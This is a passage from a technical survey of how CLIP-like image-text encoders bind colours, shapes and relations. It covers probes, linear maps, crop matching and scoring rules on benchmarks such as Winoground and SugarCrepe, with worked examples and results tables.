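A model may score higher on a benchmark only because it has become better at recognising individual parts of a description, such as a sofa. Gandhi and colleagues' test, SCoDA, separates this from the ability to handle the same part in a longer description. It replaces each part, for example "sofa" with "chair", once in a short sentence about that part and once in the full caption. The test covers about 24,600 captions and has no swap negatives.

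Recognition is a model's accuracy on the short sentences. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy which the model loses in the full captions:

gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions / accuracy in short sentences).

The last column below follows from the two before it. All the models are versions of the same small CLIP.

| | Gain on SugarCrepe (points) | Recognition (%) | Gap (%) | Accuracy in full captions (%) |
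|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 69.5 | 2.28 | 67.9 |
| NegCLIP | 4.0 | 72.8 | 3.02 | 70.6 |
| CE-CLIP | 5.9 | 72.6 | 3.72 | 69.9 |
| CLIC | 3.0 | 70.8 | −0.75 | 71.3 |
| MACCO | 3.6 | 70.8 | 0.43 | 70.5 |

SugarCrepe ranks the models badly. CE-CLIP gained the most on it, but has a wider gap than plain CLIP. CE-CLIP keeps most of its recognition gain in full captions, where it beats CLIP by 2 points, so the wider gap doesn't mean that it got worse at them. CLIC gained the least on SugarCrepe of these four models, but has the highest accuracy in full captions. Its negative gap means that the surrounding words help it slightly.

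These gaps look tiny partly because the formula doesn't correct for guessing, which would score 50%. CLIP's recognition score is only 19.5 points above that, so its 1.6-point drop in accuracy is a loss of about 8% of its above-chance performance. For CE-CLIP, the loss is about 12%.

Gandhi and colleagues then asked what makes long captions hard. They gave 15 models a choice of five captions, in which the four wrong ones changed only objects, only attributes or only relations. A regression estimated how accuracy changed with the number of objects, attributes and relations in the caption, holding the other two constant. Accuracy fell as captions contained more of the kind being tested. For example, more attributes made a wrong attribute harder to notice, while more objects or relations made little difference or helped slightly. When objects were tested, this drop was much smaller in joint models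 and multimodal language models than in dual encoders, but when attributes were tested, it remained large in all three types.

Part of the effect could come from the pictures. The program that built the captions favoured large, common objects, so captions with many objects probably include more that are small or hard to spot. To test the effect of language alone, Gandhi and colleagues measured the distance between the text vectors of the right and wrong captions in the dual encoders. That distance also shrank more when they added parts of the same kind than when they added others, even after they accounted for the number of words. For example, changing one colour moves the vector less in a caption that already mentions several colours.

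## Linear probes: what CLIP's separate image and text vectors contain

NegCLIP and its successors change CLIP's weights, so their gains don't show what the original vectors lacked. When CLIP fails to match "red cube and blue sphere" to its picture, one of the two vectors may not record which colour goes with which shape, or both may record it in forms that the dot product can't compare. Diwan and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation after separating paraphrases of Winoground's twin captions, though mainly for joint models. A small correction to the existing vectors might be enough to fix such a mismatch, but missing information requires better encoders.

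### Predicting a colour from one vector

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP's image and text vectors separately. They used three sets of computer-generated pictures of two objects. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE show animals. In PUG:SPAR, the left animal is always blue or made of grass and the right one is always red or made of stone, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove that link, with eight colours that can appear on either side.

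They first had CLIP choose between the true caption and one with the two colours (or materials) swapped. Then they trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The probe for cubes takes a CLIP vector z and computes a score w·z + b for each colour, where each colour has its own weights w and constant b. It picks the colour with the highest score. Training adjusts only these weights and constants, not CLIP's encoder. All figures are percentages.

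| | Choosing the true caption (chance 50) | Colour from image vector | Colour from text vector | Chance for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56 | 96 | 100 | 12.5 |
| PUG:SPAR | 51 | 99 | 99 | 25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 12.5 |

The probes could not have memorised whole scenes, because the test scenes contain pairs of objects absent from training. If the test set includes "blue cube and red sphere", the training scenes include blue cubes next to other objects, but never next to a red sphere. An important limitation is that the test doesn't require the probe to handle a colour and shape that never appeared together in training.

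### What a bag of words would score

The chance level of 12.5% makes the probes look better than they are. Suppose a vector records only that a CLEVR scene contains red, blue, a cube and a sphere. A probe for the cube's colour can rule out the other six colours and guess between red and blue. In an eighth of the combinations, the two objects have the same colour and the probe is always right. A probe on a strict bag of words would therefore score 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or about 56%. On the animal pictures it would score 50%.

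As a control for this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to list the colours in a CLEVR scene, with no reward for linking colours to objects. Probes on these encoders' vectors scored 66% for images and 85% for text. Because CLIP does much better, Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding. But both scores are above 56%, and 85% is closer to CLIP's 100% than to the score of a strict bag of words. An encoder trained to list colours still keeps some other information from its input, which a probe can detect. A successful probe therefore shows that a vector contains some information, but not that training taught the encoder to represent it or that the model uses it.

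Even untrained networks pass this kind of test fairly often. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) ran probes on encoders with random weights. The probes ranked both objects in a scene above every absent object for 60% of captions and 71% of images, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP.

A visual search test by Koishigarina and colleagues has a better control. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contain one red sphere. Both kinds of picture contain the same four concepts (red, green, sphere and cube). Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects. The classifiers performed at chance on vectors from an untrained CLIP. The trained CLIP also performed at chance when it had to choose between two captions. Each test used only 100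 pictures, but guessing would be very unlikely to produce 80% accuracy. CLIP's image vectors therefore contain some binding information learned in training.

Linear probes recover less information about which colour belongs to which object from CLIP's image vectors when scenes are crowded. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of CLEVR objects from two to ten, the probes' accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 80%. Part of the decline occurs because the test becomes stricter, as a scene may contain several cubes and the probe has to name all their colours.

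Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a measure that gives no credit for knowing which features are present. Write O for the objects in a scene, F for the features and Z for the model's representation. H is uncertainty in bits. The share of binding information in the representation is then

1 − H(O | Z, F) / H(O | F).

Suppose a scene contains either a red cube and a blue sphere or a blue cube and a red sphere, with equal probability. Knowing the four features leaves one bit of uncertainty about which scene it is, so H(O | F) = 1. A bag of words doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so it scores zero, even though a probe on it would be right half the time. A probe that is right 90% of the time, and equally confident each time, leaves about 0.47 bits and scores 0.53, so a probe can be highly accurate while recovering only about half of the information.

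Huang and colleagues applied the measure to several image encoders, using scenes with shared features and hidden parts. The single summary vector held less than half of the binding information, mostly in a quadratic form that a linear probe can't read, because reading it requires multiplying the vector's entries together. The vectors for the separate image regions together held nearly all of the binding information, which suggests that much of the loss occurs when the encoder condenses a picture into one vector.

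### Restoring the match with a linear map

Some invented vectors show how two encoders can both record binding and still fail to match:

| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Image vector | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Text vector | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, −1) |

The first two numbers stand for the colours and shapes present. The third number encodes the arrangement in image vectors, and the fourth encodes it in caption vectors. One linear probe could perfectly distinguish the two pictures, and another could distinguish the two captions. But the dot product of the first picture with either caption is 2, so both captions score the same. A matrix that moves the fourth number into third place turns the captions into (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1, 0). The dot products are then 3 for the correct caption and 1 for the other.

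Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix, A, and replaced CLIP's score with image · (A × text). They started from the identity matrix, which leaves the vectors unchanged, and trained it contrastively with swap negatives, keeping both encoders frozen. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million parameters in that version of CLIP. On test scenes, the matrix raised accuracy in choosing the true caption from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

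The probes' weights support this explanation. If CLIP's image and text vectors encoded "the cube is red" in the same way, the image and text probes would have similar weights. The cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. Applying the map raised it to 0.75 and 0.65.

Most of CLIP's failure on these scenes therefore comes from the comparison. The evidence is weaker for real photographs. The next table gives percentages for a small CLIP, the same CLIP with a linear map trained on COCO, and NegCLIP.

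| | ARO relations | ARO attributes | ARO COCO order | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63 | 63 | 48 | 62 |
| Map trained without swap negatives | 59 | 64 | 32 | 69 |
| Map trained with swap negatives | 82 | 69 | 81 | 74 |
| NegCLIP | 81 | 71 | 86 | 75 |

The map gets close to NegCLIP without changing either encoder, so most of NegCLIP's gains on these tests didn't require new information in the vectors. But the information the map uses may not be binding. The swap negatives for COCO include phrases such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped", so the map, like NegCLIP, could learn to penalise odd captions. CLIP's image vectors lie in a separate region from its text vectors, so they share a large component. If the map shifts the vectors of odd captions in the opposite direction to that component, their scores fall with every image. When trained without swap negatives,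 the map did worse than plain CLIP on ARO's relation and order tests but kept more than half of its gain on SugarCrepe's swaps. NegCLIP's control showed the same pattern. The synthetic scenes don't allow this shortcut, because "blue cube and red sphere" is no odder than "red cube and blue sphere".

The map trained on COCO lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects from 56% to 46% and left the What's Up score at 31%. A separate map trained on half of the What's Up data, with wrong prepositions as negatives, reached 54% on the other half. CLIP's vectors must therefore contain some spatial information that the usual comparison misses, although the two halves show very similar scenes.

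Koishigarina and colleagues found a much more serious limit with an older version of the CLEVR test, which keeps some colour-shape pairs out of training. If no training scene contains a brown cube, for example, the map has to align "brown cube" based on other brown things and other cubes. It scored 1.29% on this version, compared with 94.3% when every pair appeared somewhere in training. The map therefore seems to learn how particular pairs correspond rather than a general rule for attaching colours to shapes.

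### Reconstructing captions from text vectors

The text probes' perfect scores seem to contradict the caption study by Kamath and colleagues, in which the language model T5 could rarely reconstruct sentences such as "a cat chasing a dog" from CLIP's text vectors. They trained T5 on about three million web captions and tested it on 18,100 short prompts, many deliberately strange, such as "a crab lifting a rhino".

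Excluding prompts with counting or negation, T5 exactly reproduced 13.2% of the prompts from the small CLIP's vectors and 28.5% from the larger CLIP's. Across four image-text models, it reproduced 34% of prompts where order matters little, such as "a cat and a dog", and 15.8% where it matters more. Requiring an exact match underrates CLIP, because T5 often adds details, such as when it turned "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand".

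Another of their measures avoids this problem. Among prompts where an attribute has to go with the right object, they took the cases in which T5 produced all the right words and counted how often it put them in the wrong order. It did so in 51.8% of these cases for the small CLIP and 55.5% for the larger one, roughly what it would get by guessing between two arrangements. The figure for NegCLIP was 37.2%. Yet Koishigarina's probes named the right colour 99% to 100% of the time from the larger CLIP's text vectors.

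The two results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Each probe predicts one fact about one shape, after training on captions with the same template and the same few words. T5 has to reconstruct a whole sentence, with hundreds of possible nouns, from a vector unlike most of those in its training. It may also write the more plausible "a dog chasing a cat" when the vector doesn't determine which animal is chasing. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, but T5's limits don't fully explain the failure, since it did far better with vectors from an encoder trained for the purpose. CLIP's text vectors seem to record binding in a form that a probe can learn for a small, fixed vocabulary but that doesn't carry over easily to new words.

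The text vector can't explain every failure, however. Kamath and colleagues also used 600 pairs of real images whose captions differ by one word. The larger CLIP failed the image score on 96% of the pairs where T5 got at least one caption wrong, but it also failed on 59% of the pairs where T5 recovered both captions.

CLIP's text vector preserves spatial relations less well than colours. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, wrote captions of up to five template sentences and changed one word, for example from "A light is outside a shop" to "A light is inside a shop". They trained a linear probe to identify the relation in the original captions, then measured how far above chance it identified the new relation in the edited ones. They compared this with a probe given only word counts. The probe on CLIP's text vector reached 94% of the word-count probe's above-chance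 score for colours but only 19% for relations. With single-sentence captions, it reached 98% and 52%. A probe could identify the relation almost perfectly at the position of the relation word, before the encoder condenses the caption into one vector.

Neither part of this experiment tests binding, because a bag of words is enough to detect that "outside" has become "inside". But the experiment helps explain why Kamath and colleagues could reconstruct "an orange cat and a dog" more often than "a cat to the left of a dog". The final vector often lacks the relation word, and without it the vector can't encode which animal is on the left.

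Garg and Shani also swapped the two nouns in captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. The probe was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% from word counts alone. They take this as a sign that the vectors weakly encode which object is where. The result is hard to interpret, because a sentence's structure doesn't determine whether it is the original. The probe can succeed on new captions only by learning which arrangements are more common, such as cats on mats rather than mats on cats. Its accuracy could therefore be low even if the encoder recorded the order of the nouns perfectly.

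A more direct test would be to probe for which noun is the subject and which is the object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) did this for three text-only encoders. Linear probes trained on 23,717 sentences picked each noun from a list of 77 with nearly perfect accuracy, except for the object in one encoder, ModernBERT. A single text vector can therefore hold grammatical roles in a form that a linear probe can read. The colour probes don't establish this for CLIP, because an adjective stands next to its noun, while a subject and an object can be several words apart.

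### How CLIP combines colours and shapes

Uselis and colleagues asked why binding information that is easy to read within each vector does not align between image and text vectors. They first estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging CLIP's vectors for all scenes that contain it. The sum of a scene's two object vectors came close to CLIP's vector for the whole scene, accounting for up to 92% of the variation among captions and 84% among PUG:SPARE images.

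These sums can be edited, for example by subtracting the vector for "red cube" from a scene's vector and adding the one for "blue cube". The edited vector's nearest neighbour was the intended scene in 99% of cases for captions and 100% for CLEVR images. When the two objects in the scene shared a colour or a shape, this fell to 73% for captions and 38% or 39% for images.

Subtracting both object vectors from a scene's vector also removed the information the probes had been using. Their accuracy at identifying the objects fell from 100% to 4% for captions and from 96% to 1% for images. When the separate vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" were subtracted instead, accuracy was still 99% for captions and 85% for images. The vector for "red cube" must therefore contain something beyond the sum of "red" and "cube", and this extra part encodes which color goes with which shape.

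The extra part is small, since sums of colour and animal vectors, which are bags of concepts, account for up to 84% of the variation among captions and 71% among images. This may be why swapping two colours barely changes the cosine between an image and a caption, even though a probe trained to detect the swap does so reliably.

Uselis and colleagues tested whether the extra part follows a rule. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested them on scenes made entirely of new pairs. They then applied probes trained on CLIP's real vectors to the predicted ones. The probes identified the separate concepts in 97% of cases for images and 100% for text, but the objects in only 17% and 21%. These are the best results across many network sizes and amounts of training data. Two other kinds of predictor did no better.

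On this evidence, CLIP treats each colour-shape pair as a partly separate case. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the image and text encoders each learn their own special cases, with no shared rule to keep them aligned on new pairs. This fits the linear map's 94.3% on familiar pairs and 1.29% on new ones, but it remains an interpretation because they didn't test whether changing the complexity of CLIP's rule improves matching. The image result is also less certain because CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes from which to learn a rule, though CLIP failed the text test even with 400 objects. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, did no better than CLIP at 10%, so contrastive training on captions can't be the only cause.

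To test whether dual encoders can learn a general rule, Uselis and colleagues trained their own from scratch on artificial scenes. One encoder received a scene of up to two objects as a list of symbols, and the other received a single object or concept. The models had to match objects to scenes, including objects whose combination of features never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, they did this accurately after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was usually enough, but with 125,000, accuracy was below chance at 30% and nearly perfect at 40%. A version that received pictures instead of symbols gave similar results.

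The successful models combined concepts by something close to multiplication. To see why this helps, give the concepts these vectors:

| Red | Blue | Cube | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Adding all four vectors gives (5, 4), whichever colour goes with which shape. Multiplying each colour by its shape, entry by entry, before adding gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for "red cube and blue sphere" and (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2) for "blue cube and red sphere". This rule separates the two scenes, and it gives a vector for a green cube once "green" and "cube" have vectors. Across about 500 models, those whose scene vectors fitted a product of this general kind also tended to recognise new objects best. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the same form to CLIP, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

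Dual encoders can therefore learn to bind colours to shapes in a way that extends to new pairs. But this training made binding much easier to learn than CLIP's did. It used descriptions of one object at a time and included incorrect ones made by swapping features between objects in the same scene. CLIP learned from whole web captions, with little help of this kind.

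## Frozen encoders compared in a different way

The linear map by Koishigarina and colleagues corrected CLIP's comparison for familiar pairs of colour and shape but not for new ones. Other researchers also keep both encoders frozen but change the comparison more radically. Some match parts of the image with parts of the caption, while others keep CLIP's similarity scores and change the rule for assigning captions to images.

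### Matching image crops to phrases

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, built a test called BISCOR-CTRL from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "A large cube and a small cylinder" and "A small cube and a large cylinder". The second picture re-renders the first scene with only the swapped property changed, so the two have the same style and layout. The test has 1,000 items each for colour, size, material and quantity. None involves an action, so the test measures whether models match properties to the right objects, but not whether they represent who does what to whom.

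Their method scores a picture and a caption in four steps:

1. Cut the picture into 270 overlapping crops of different sizes and enlarge each one to the encoder's input size.
2. Split the caption into phrases. "A red cube and a blue sphere" gives "red cube", "blue sphere" and the full caption.
3. Encode all the crops and phrases with the frozen encoders, and find the crop most similar to each phrase.
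4. Average these highest similarities.

The table gives group scores with the usual comparison and then with this method. Chance is 16.7%. Perception Encoder is another recent dual encoder.

| | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5 → 76.5 | 0.7 → 15.7 | 0.2 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 1.4 → 24.9 |
| Perception Encoder | 5.9 → 91.3 | 7.7 → 55.5 | 10.9 → 16.9 | 9.4 → 15.3 | 8.5 → 44.7 |
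| Perception Encoder, giant | 5.8 → 97.4 | 2.6 → 92.1 | 1.0 → 6.7 | 5.8 → 15.5 | 3.8 → 52.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.7 → 94.9 | 1.5 → 68.3 | 9.6 → 7.1 | 3.1 → 20.2 | 4.5 → 47.6 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 6.0 → 96.2 | 2.4 → 91.7 | 6.6 → 18.1 | 4.4 → 19.7 | 4.8 → 56.4 |

The averages rise from 1–9% to 25–56%, but almost all of the gain comes from colour and material. Size and quantity stay close to chance or below it. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, an earlier paper by the same group, explains why. When a crop containing only a cube is enlarged to fill the frame, it no longer shows whether the cube is large or small. A picture of three spheres also has crops with only two of them, so the phrase "two spheres" closely matches part of the wrong picture.

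### How much the splitting contributes

A strict bag of words would also pass this test for colour. Suppose an encoder records only which of the concepts red, blue, cube and sphere are present, with a 1 for each, and a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere. The phrases "red cube" and "blue sphere" each match the crop of their object with a cosine of 1. The wrong caption gives "blue cube" and "red sphere", which match neither crop fully. Their highest cosine is 0.71, with the whole picture. Both full captions match the whole picture with a cosine of 1. Averaging the three scores gives 1 for the right caption and 0.80 for the wrong one.

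In this example, the binding happens outside the encoder, because the phrase groups the words and the crop groups the visual features. The high colour scores therefore show that the encoders recognise a red cube on its own. They are not evidence that CLIP's vector for the whole scene records which object is red.

Miranda and colleagues took their phrases from the same scene descriptions that produced the captions, so the splits were perfect. To check how much this mattered, they repeated the test with phrases from spaCy, a standard grammar program. The average score went from 24.9% to 25.5% for CLIP, stayed at 44.7% for Perception Encoder and fell from 47.6% to 45.7% for SigLIP 2. Perfect splits were therefore unnecessary, at least for captions that follow a simple template. Splitting the caption without cropping the picture didn't help. In development tests, CLIP's colour score was 1.2%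 with neither step, 1.1% with splitting alone and 74.9% with both. Cropping alone couldn't help a bag-of-words text encoder, which ignores word order, because an unsplit caption and its swapped version would still have the same vector.

Ordinary captions are harder to split into phrases, so *Adding simple structure* used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to split them. Gemini produced faulty phrases for 59% of the BiVLC swaps that the giant SigLIP 2 still got wrong. Its phrases improved when it was given both captions at once, and group scores rose by 2 to 4 points, but this would not be possible in normal use.

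The gains on natural images were also smaller. On BiVLC's swaps, the method raised CLIP's group score from 13.7% to 17.0% and the giant SigLIP 2's from 7.8% to 29.8%. Text scores fell slightly for every model, so the improvement came from choosing between pictures. With the usual comparison, the giant SigLIP 2 had matched a human-written caption to its photograph only 10.9% of the time, because of a strong bias toward the generated picture. The new method raised this to 49.6%, so much of the gain may come from weakening that bias.

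On the whole of Winoground, CLIP's group score fell from 8.75% to 6.75%, while the two versions of SigLIP 2 gained 3 and 1.5 points. Matching phrases to crops can help determine which object is red, but not who is eating whom. Many Winoground captions are as short as "a snake eats a bird", and splitting that caption gives "snake" and "bird", the same pieces as when the bird eats the snake. Only the full caption distinguishes the two scenes, so the method has to use the ordinary comparison.

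The method is also slow. Scoring BISCOR-CTRL with the giant SigLIP 2 took 21 hours instead of 6 minutes.

### A small transformer on patch and word vectors

CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the picture, and its text encoder computes one for each word or part of a word. The usual comparison uses only one summary vector from each encoder. Miranda and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer that computes a matching score from the patch and word vectors together. The transformer has 13.3 million parameters, about 9% as many as CLIP, which stays frozen. This is a better test of what the encoders retain than the crops are, because the image encoder processes the picture only once and the caption stays whole.

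They compared it with two alternatives. One retrains all of CLIP and keeps the usual cosine similarity. The other trains the same small transformer on only the two summary vectors, to check whether the extra parameters explain the gain. All three models were trained on COCO plus machine-generated wrong captions and images that match those captions. The table gives accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps and group scores on the other two tests.

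| | SugarCrepe swaps | BiVLC swaps | BISCOR-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.3 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| CLIP, fully retrained | 72.0 | 27.9 | 1.9 |
| NegCLIP | 76.6 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Transformer on summary vectors | 68.8 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| Transformer on patch and word vectors | 77.1 | 39.0 | 13.2 |
| Chance | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Retraining the encoders improved their scores on SugarCrepe and BiVLC, which come from COCO, as the training data does, but not on the unfamiliar synthetic scenes. Four other methods that retrain the encoders, including TripletCLIP, scored between 1.2% and 1.7% on those scenes. Miranda and colleagues conclude that the failure comes more from how the encoders' outputs are compared than from the encoders themselves.

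On the synthetic scenes, their patch-and-word transformer scored below chance, with 13.2%, or 15.1% when trained on plain COCO. The plain COCO version scored 49.5% on colour and between 0.1% and 9.2% on the other three properties. The same design on top of Perception Encoder did better, averaging 30.0% against 8.5% for the usual comparison, but again only colour (72.4%) was far above chance. So mainly the ability to bind colours transferred to new scenes. On BiVLC's swaps, fully retraining Perception Encoder worked about as well as adding the transformer (43.7% against 42.9%).

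The version trained on plain COCO got 76.3% of SugarCrepe's swaps right, even though it had only ordinary contrastive training, in batches of 50, and no swap negatives. Fully retraining CLIP on the same data gave 68.9%. The shortcut hypothesis can't explain that difference, since both models had the same weak incentive to learn word order.

The transformer did badly on summary vectors, but that doesn't prove that these vectors lack binding information. The linear map recovered binding from them after training on similar synthetic scenes, and this transformer had no such training. Still, the contrast fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that region vectors keep much more binding information than the summary vector. A drawback of the transformer is that it mixes image and text before scoring, so the system is now a joint model and has to process each image-text pair separately.

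Access to patches is not enough by itself. Song and colleagues compared each word's vector with CLIP's patch vectors without any additional training, and every variant scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. Such a comparison checks whether something in the picture matches "red" and something matches "cube", but the same patches can support both captions. Their BindCLIP instead limits the total amount of matching for each patch, so assigning a patch to one word leaves less of it for the others.

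BindCLIP made modest gains, raising accuracy on ARO's relations from 53.8% to 57.2% and getting 17 of 410 opposite pairs right on What's Up, where CLIP got 4. When Song and colleagues replaced the learned matching with one that ignored which word went with which patch, accuracy on their spatial development items fell by 5 to 14 points. It fell by at most 2.6 points on items with swapped roles, so the learned matching seems to help much more with spatial layout than with who does what.

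Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, reach a similar conclusion about logical words. A search for "umbrella and no person" returns pictures with both, even when the encoder detects each of them reliably. They attribute this to the similarity score, which behaves roughly like an average of the evidence for each concept. Their method uses the frozen encoders to score "umbrella" and "person" separately, then applies "and" and "no" to the scores, so the structure of the sentence comes from outside the encoders, as with the crops. On their own benchmark it reached 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for the best retrained model.

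### Removing what the two captions have in common

Anudeep and Poddar changed much less. Their method, mean-erasure, uses only CLIP's summary vectors and requires no training. It removes from each image vector the part that points towards the average of the two candidate captions' vectors.

Call the caption vectors c₀ and c₁, both of length 1. Write m = (c₀ + c₁)/2 for their average and d = (c₀ − c₁)/2 for half their difference. Then c₀ = m + d and c₁ = m − d, so an image vector v has the scores

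v·c₀ = v·m + v·d and v·c₁ = v·m − v·d.

The term v·m appears in both scores, so the sign of v·d alone determines which caption scores higher for the image.

The vectors m and d are at right angles because m·d = (c₀·c₀ − c₁·c₁)/4 = (1 − 1)/4 = 0. Removing the part of v along m therefore reduces v·m to zero and leaves v·d unchanged. The two scores become v·d and −v·d. Rescaling the image vector to length 1 divides both by the same positive number, so the same caption still scores higher.

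The example matrix from the Winoground section had 0.30 and 0.29 for image 0, and 0.33 and 0.34 for image 1, and the item passed only the text score. Subtracting each image's average, 0.295 and 0.335, gives the scores after erasure, before rescaling:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Image 1 | −0.005 | 0.005 |

Each caption now scores higher with its own image, and the item passes the group score. The same happens to every item that passes the text score. If each image originally scores higher with its own caption than with the other, then after mean-erasure each right pairing has a positive score and each wrong pairing a negative one, so all four comparisons come out right. An item that fails the text score also fails the group score by definition, so the group score after mean-erasure equals the original text score.

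On Winoground, mean-erasure raises CLIP's group score from 9% to 31%, which was already its text score. Four other versions of CLIP and SigLIP gain 21 to 27 points and end between 28% and 37%. But chance on the group score also rises, from 16.7% to 25%, because it now equals chance on the text score. CLIP therefore moves from well below chance to 6 points above it.

Even those 6 points come mostly from the 26 short items, such as "fire truck" and "truck fire", that had already inflated its text score.

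The method works better on ColorSwap, a test of which object has which colour that has the same design. CLIP's group score there rises from 12.0% to 35.7%, and the largest SigLIP's from 37.0% to 67.3%. Better encoders also score higher on ColorSwap under the usual comparison. Delisle and Perona report ColorSwap group scores of 8.7% for a small CLIP and 32.0% for a much larger one trained on more data. The same two models score 7.5% and 10.5% on Winoground.

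Mean-erasure is more useful for diagnosis than for search, because it needs the two competing captions in advance. Removing the average of an unrelated pair lowered CLIP's group score on Winoground to 7.0%. Anudeep and Poddar also tried removing the average of the captions that CLIP ranked highest for each image. Using the top two raised the group score to 14.5%, but using the top sixteen lowered it to 8.75%.

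### Joint matching and its chance level

Zhu and colleagues go a step further and score the two possible pairings as wholes. An item passes joint matching if the right pairing has the higher total:

s₀₀ + s₁₁ > s₀₁ + s₁₀.

The example passes, with 0.64 against 0.62. An item can also pass when one image scores higher with the wrong caption. In an example from Anudeep and Poddar, image 0 scores 0.4 with caption 0 and 0.2 with caption 1, and image 1 scores 0.3 and 0.2. Both images score higher with caption 0, so the item fails the text score. But the difference is larger for image 0, so the correct pairs total 0.6 and the wrong pairs 0.5.

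Three quantities determine the result under every rule. The image gap is half the absolute difference between the two images' average scores, and the caption gap is half the absolute difference between the two captions' average scores. The match is (s₀₀ + s₁₁ − s₀₁ − s₁₀)/4, which is positive when the correct pairing has the higher total. In the example, the image gap is 0.02, the caption gap is 0 and the match is 0.005.

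| Rule | An item passes when | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | match > caption gap | 25% |
| Image score | match > image gap | 25% |
| Group score | match > both gaps | 16.7% |
| Group score after mean-erasure | match > caption gap | 25% |
| Joint matching | match > 0 | 50% |

Chance accuracy for joint matching is 50% because there are only two ways to pair two images with two captions. The table also shows why some corrections can't work. Bhattacharya added to CLIP's scores a term that depends only on the grammar of the two captions. This term can change the caption gap but not the match or the image gap, and CLIP's group score stayed at 9.0%.

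Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score systematically underestimates models. Their results on Winoground are:

| | Group score | Joint matching | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.25 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| SigLIP | 10.25 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.4 | – |
| Chance | 16.7 | 50 | 50 |

A model's scores can contain useful information even if it fails the group score. But SigLIP's rise from 10% to 67% looks larger than it is, because random scores would rise from 17% to 50%. Joint matching also provides information that the original task does not, namely that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures.

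The claim that GPT-4.1 surpasses people on Winoground depends on this change, because it compares the model's 91.4% under joint matching with the human group score of 85.5%. Joint matching would probably raise the human score too. On the group score, GPT-4.1 is 16 points behind people.

Zhu and colleagues also convert joint matching into an ordinary group score by training the model on the pairings it chose until it reproduces them. This adds no correct answers, and it would also raise a random guesser's score to 50%.

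### Self-training on the test items

The last column comes from Test-Time Matching, which no longer keeps the encoders frozen. It repeats these steps, usually ten times:

1. The model chooses a pairing for every item in the test set by joint matching.
2. It keeps the pairings that win by the widest margins, at first about 15% to 30% of the items.
3. It trains on those pairings as if they were correct.
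4. The required margin shrinks, so that the final round covers more than 90% of the items.

Self-training works if the model's confident choices are right more often than its other choices. It added about 5 points for CLIP and SigLIP on Winoground. It also helped on tests with only one image, where joint matching is the same as choosing the highest-scoring caption. On SugarCrepe, SigLIP's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.4% on swapped attributes and from 60.4% to 66.1% on swapped objects. Some of that gain could come from a cue such as writing style, which self-training would reinforce along with any real understanding.

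The most striking result is on What's Up, in photographs of an object to the left or right of a piece of furniture. CLIP's accuracy rose from 40.8%, which is below chance, under joint matching to 95.9% after self-training. These photographs are so alike that a model that learns any consistent rule for left and right will probably get nearly all of them correct or nearly all of them wrong. Zhu and colleagues set the starting margin separately for each model and test, and for these items they went outside their usual range because doing so gave better results. The correct answers therefore influenced the procedure indirectly, and the 95.9% is poor evidence that CLIP already represented the difference between left and right.

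They also dropped the grouping into pairs and had SigLIP match all of Winoground's captions to its images at once, using each caption once. It got 44.4% right. That is far above chance for 800 captions, but a model that always found the right pair of captions and then guessed between them would get about 50%.

### Recovered pairings and wrong caption choices

Anudeep and Poddar's totals for CLIP divide Winoground's 400 items into four groups. The last column shows how many items would fall in each group if the scores were random.

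| | CLIP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the usual group score | 36 | 67 |
| Passes only after mean-erasure | 88 | 33 |
| Passes only under joint matching | 134 | 100 |
| Fails under every rule | 142 | 200 |

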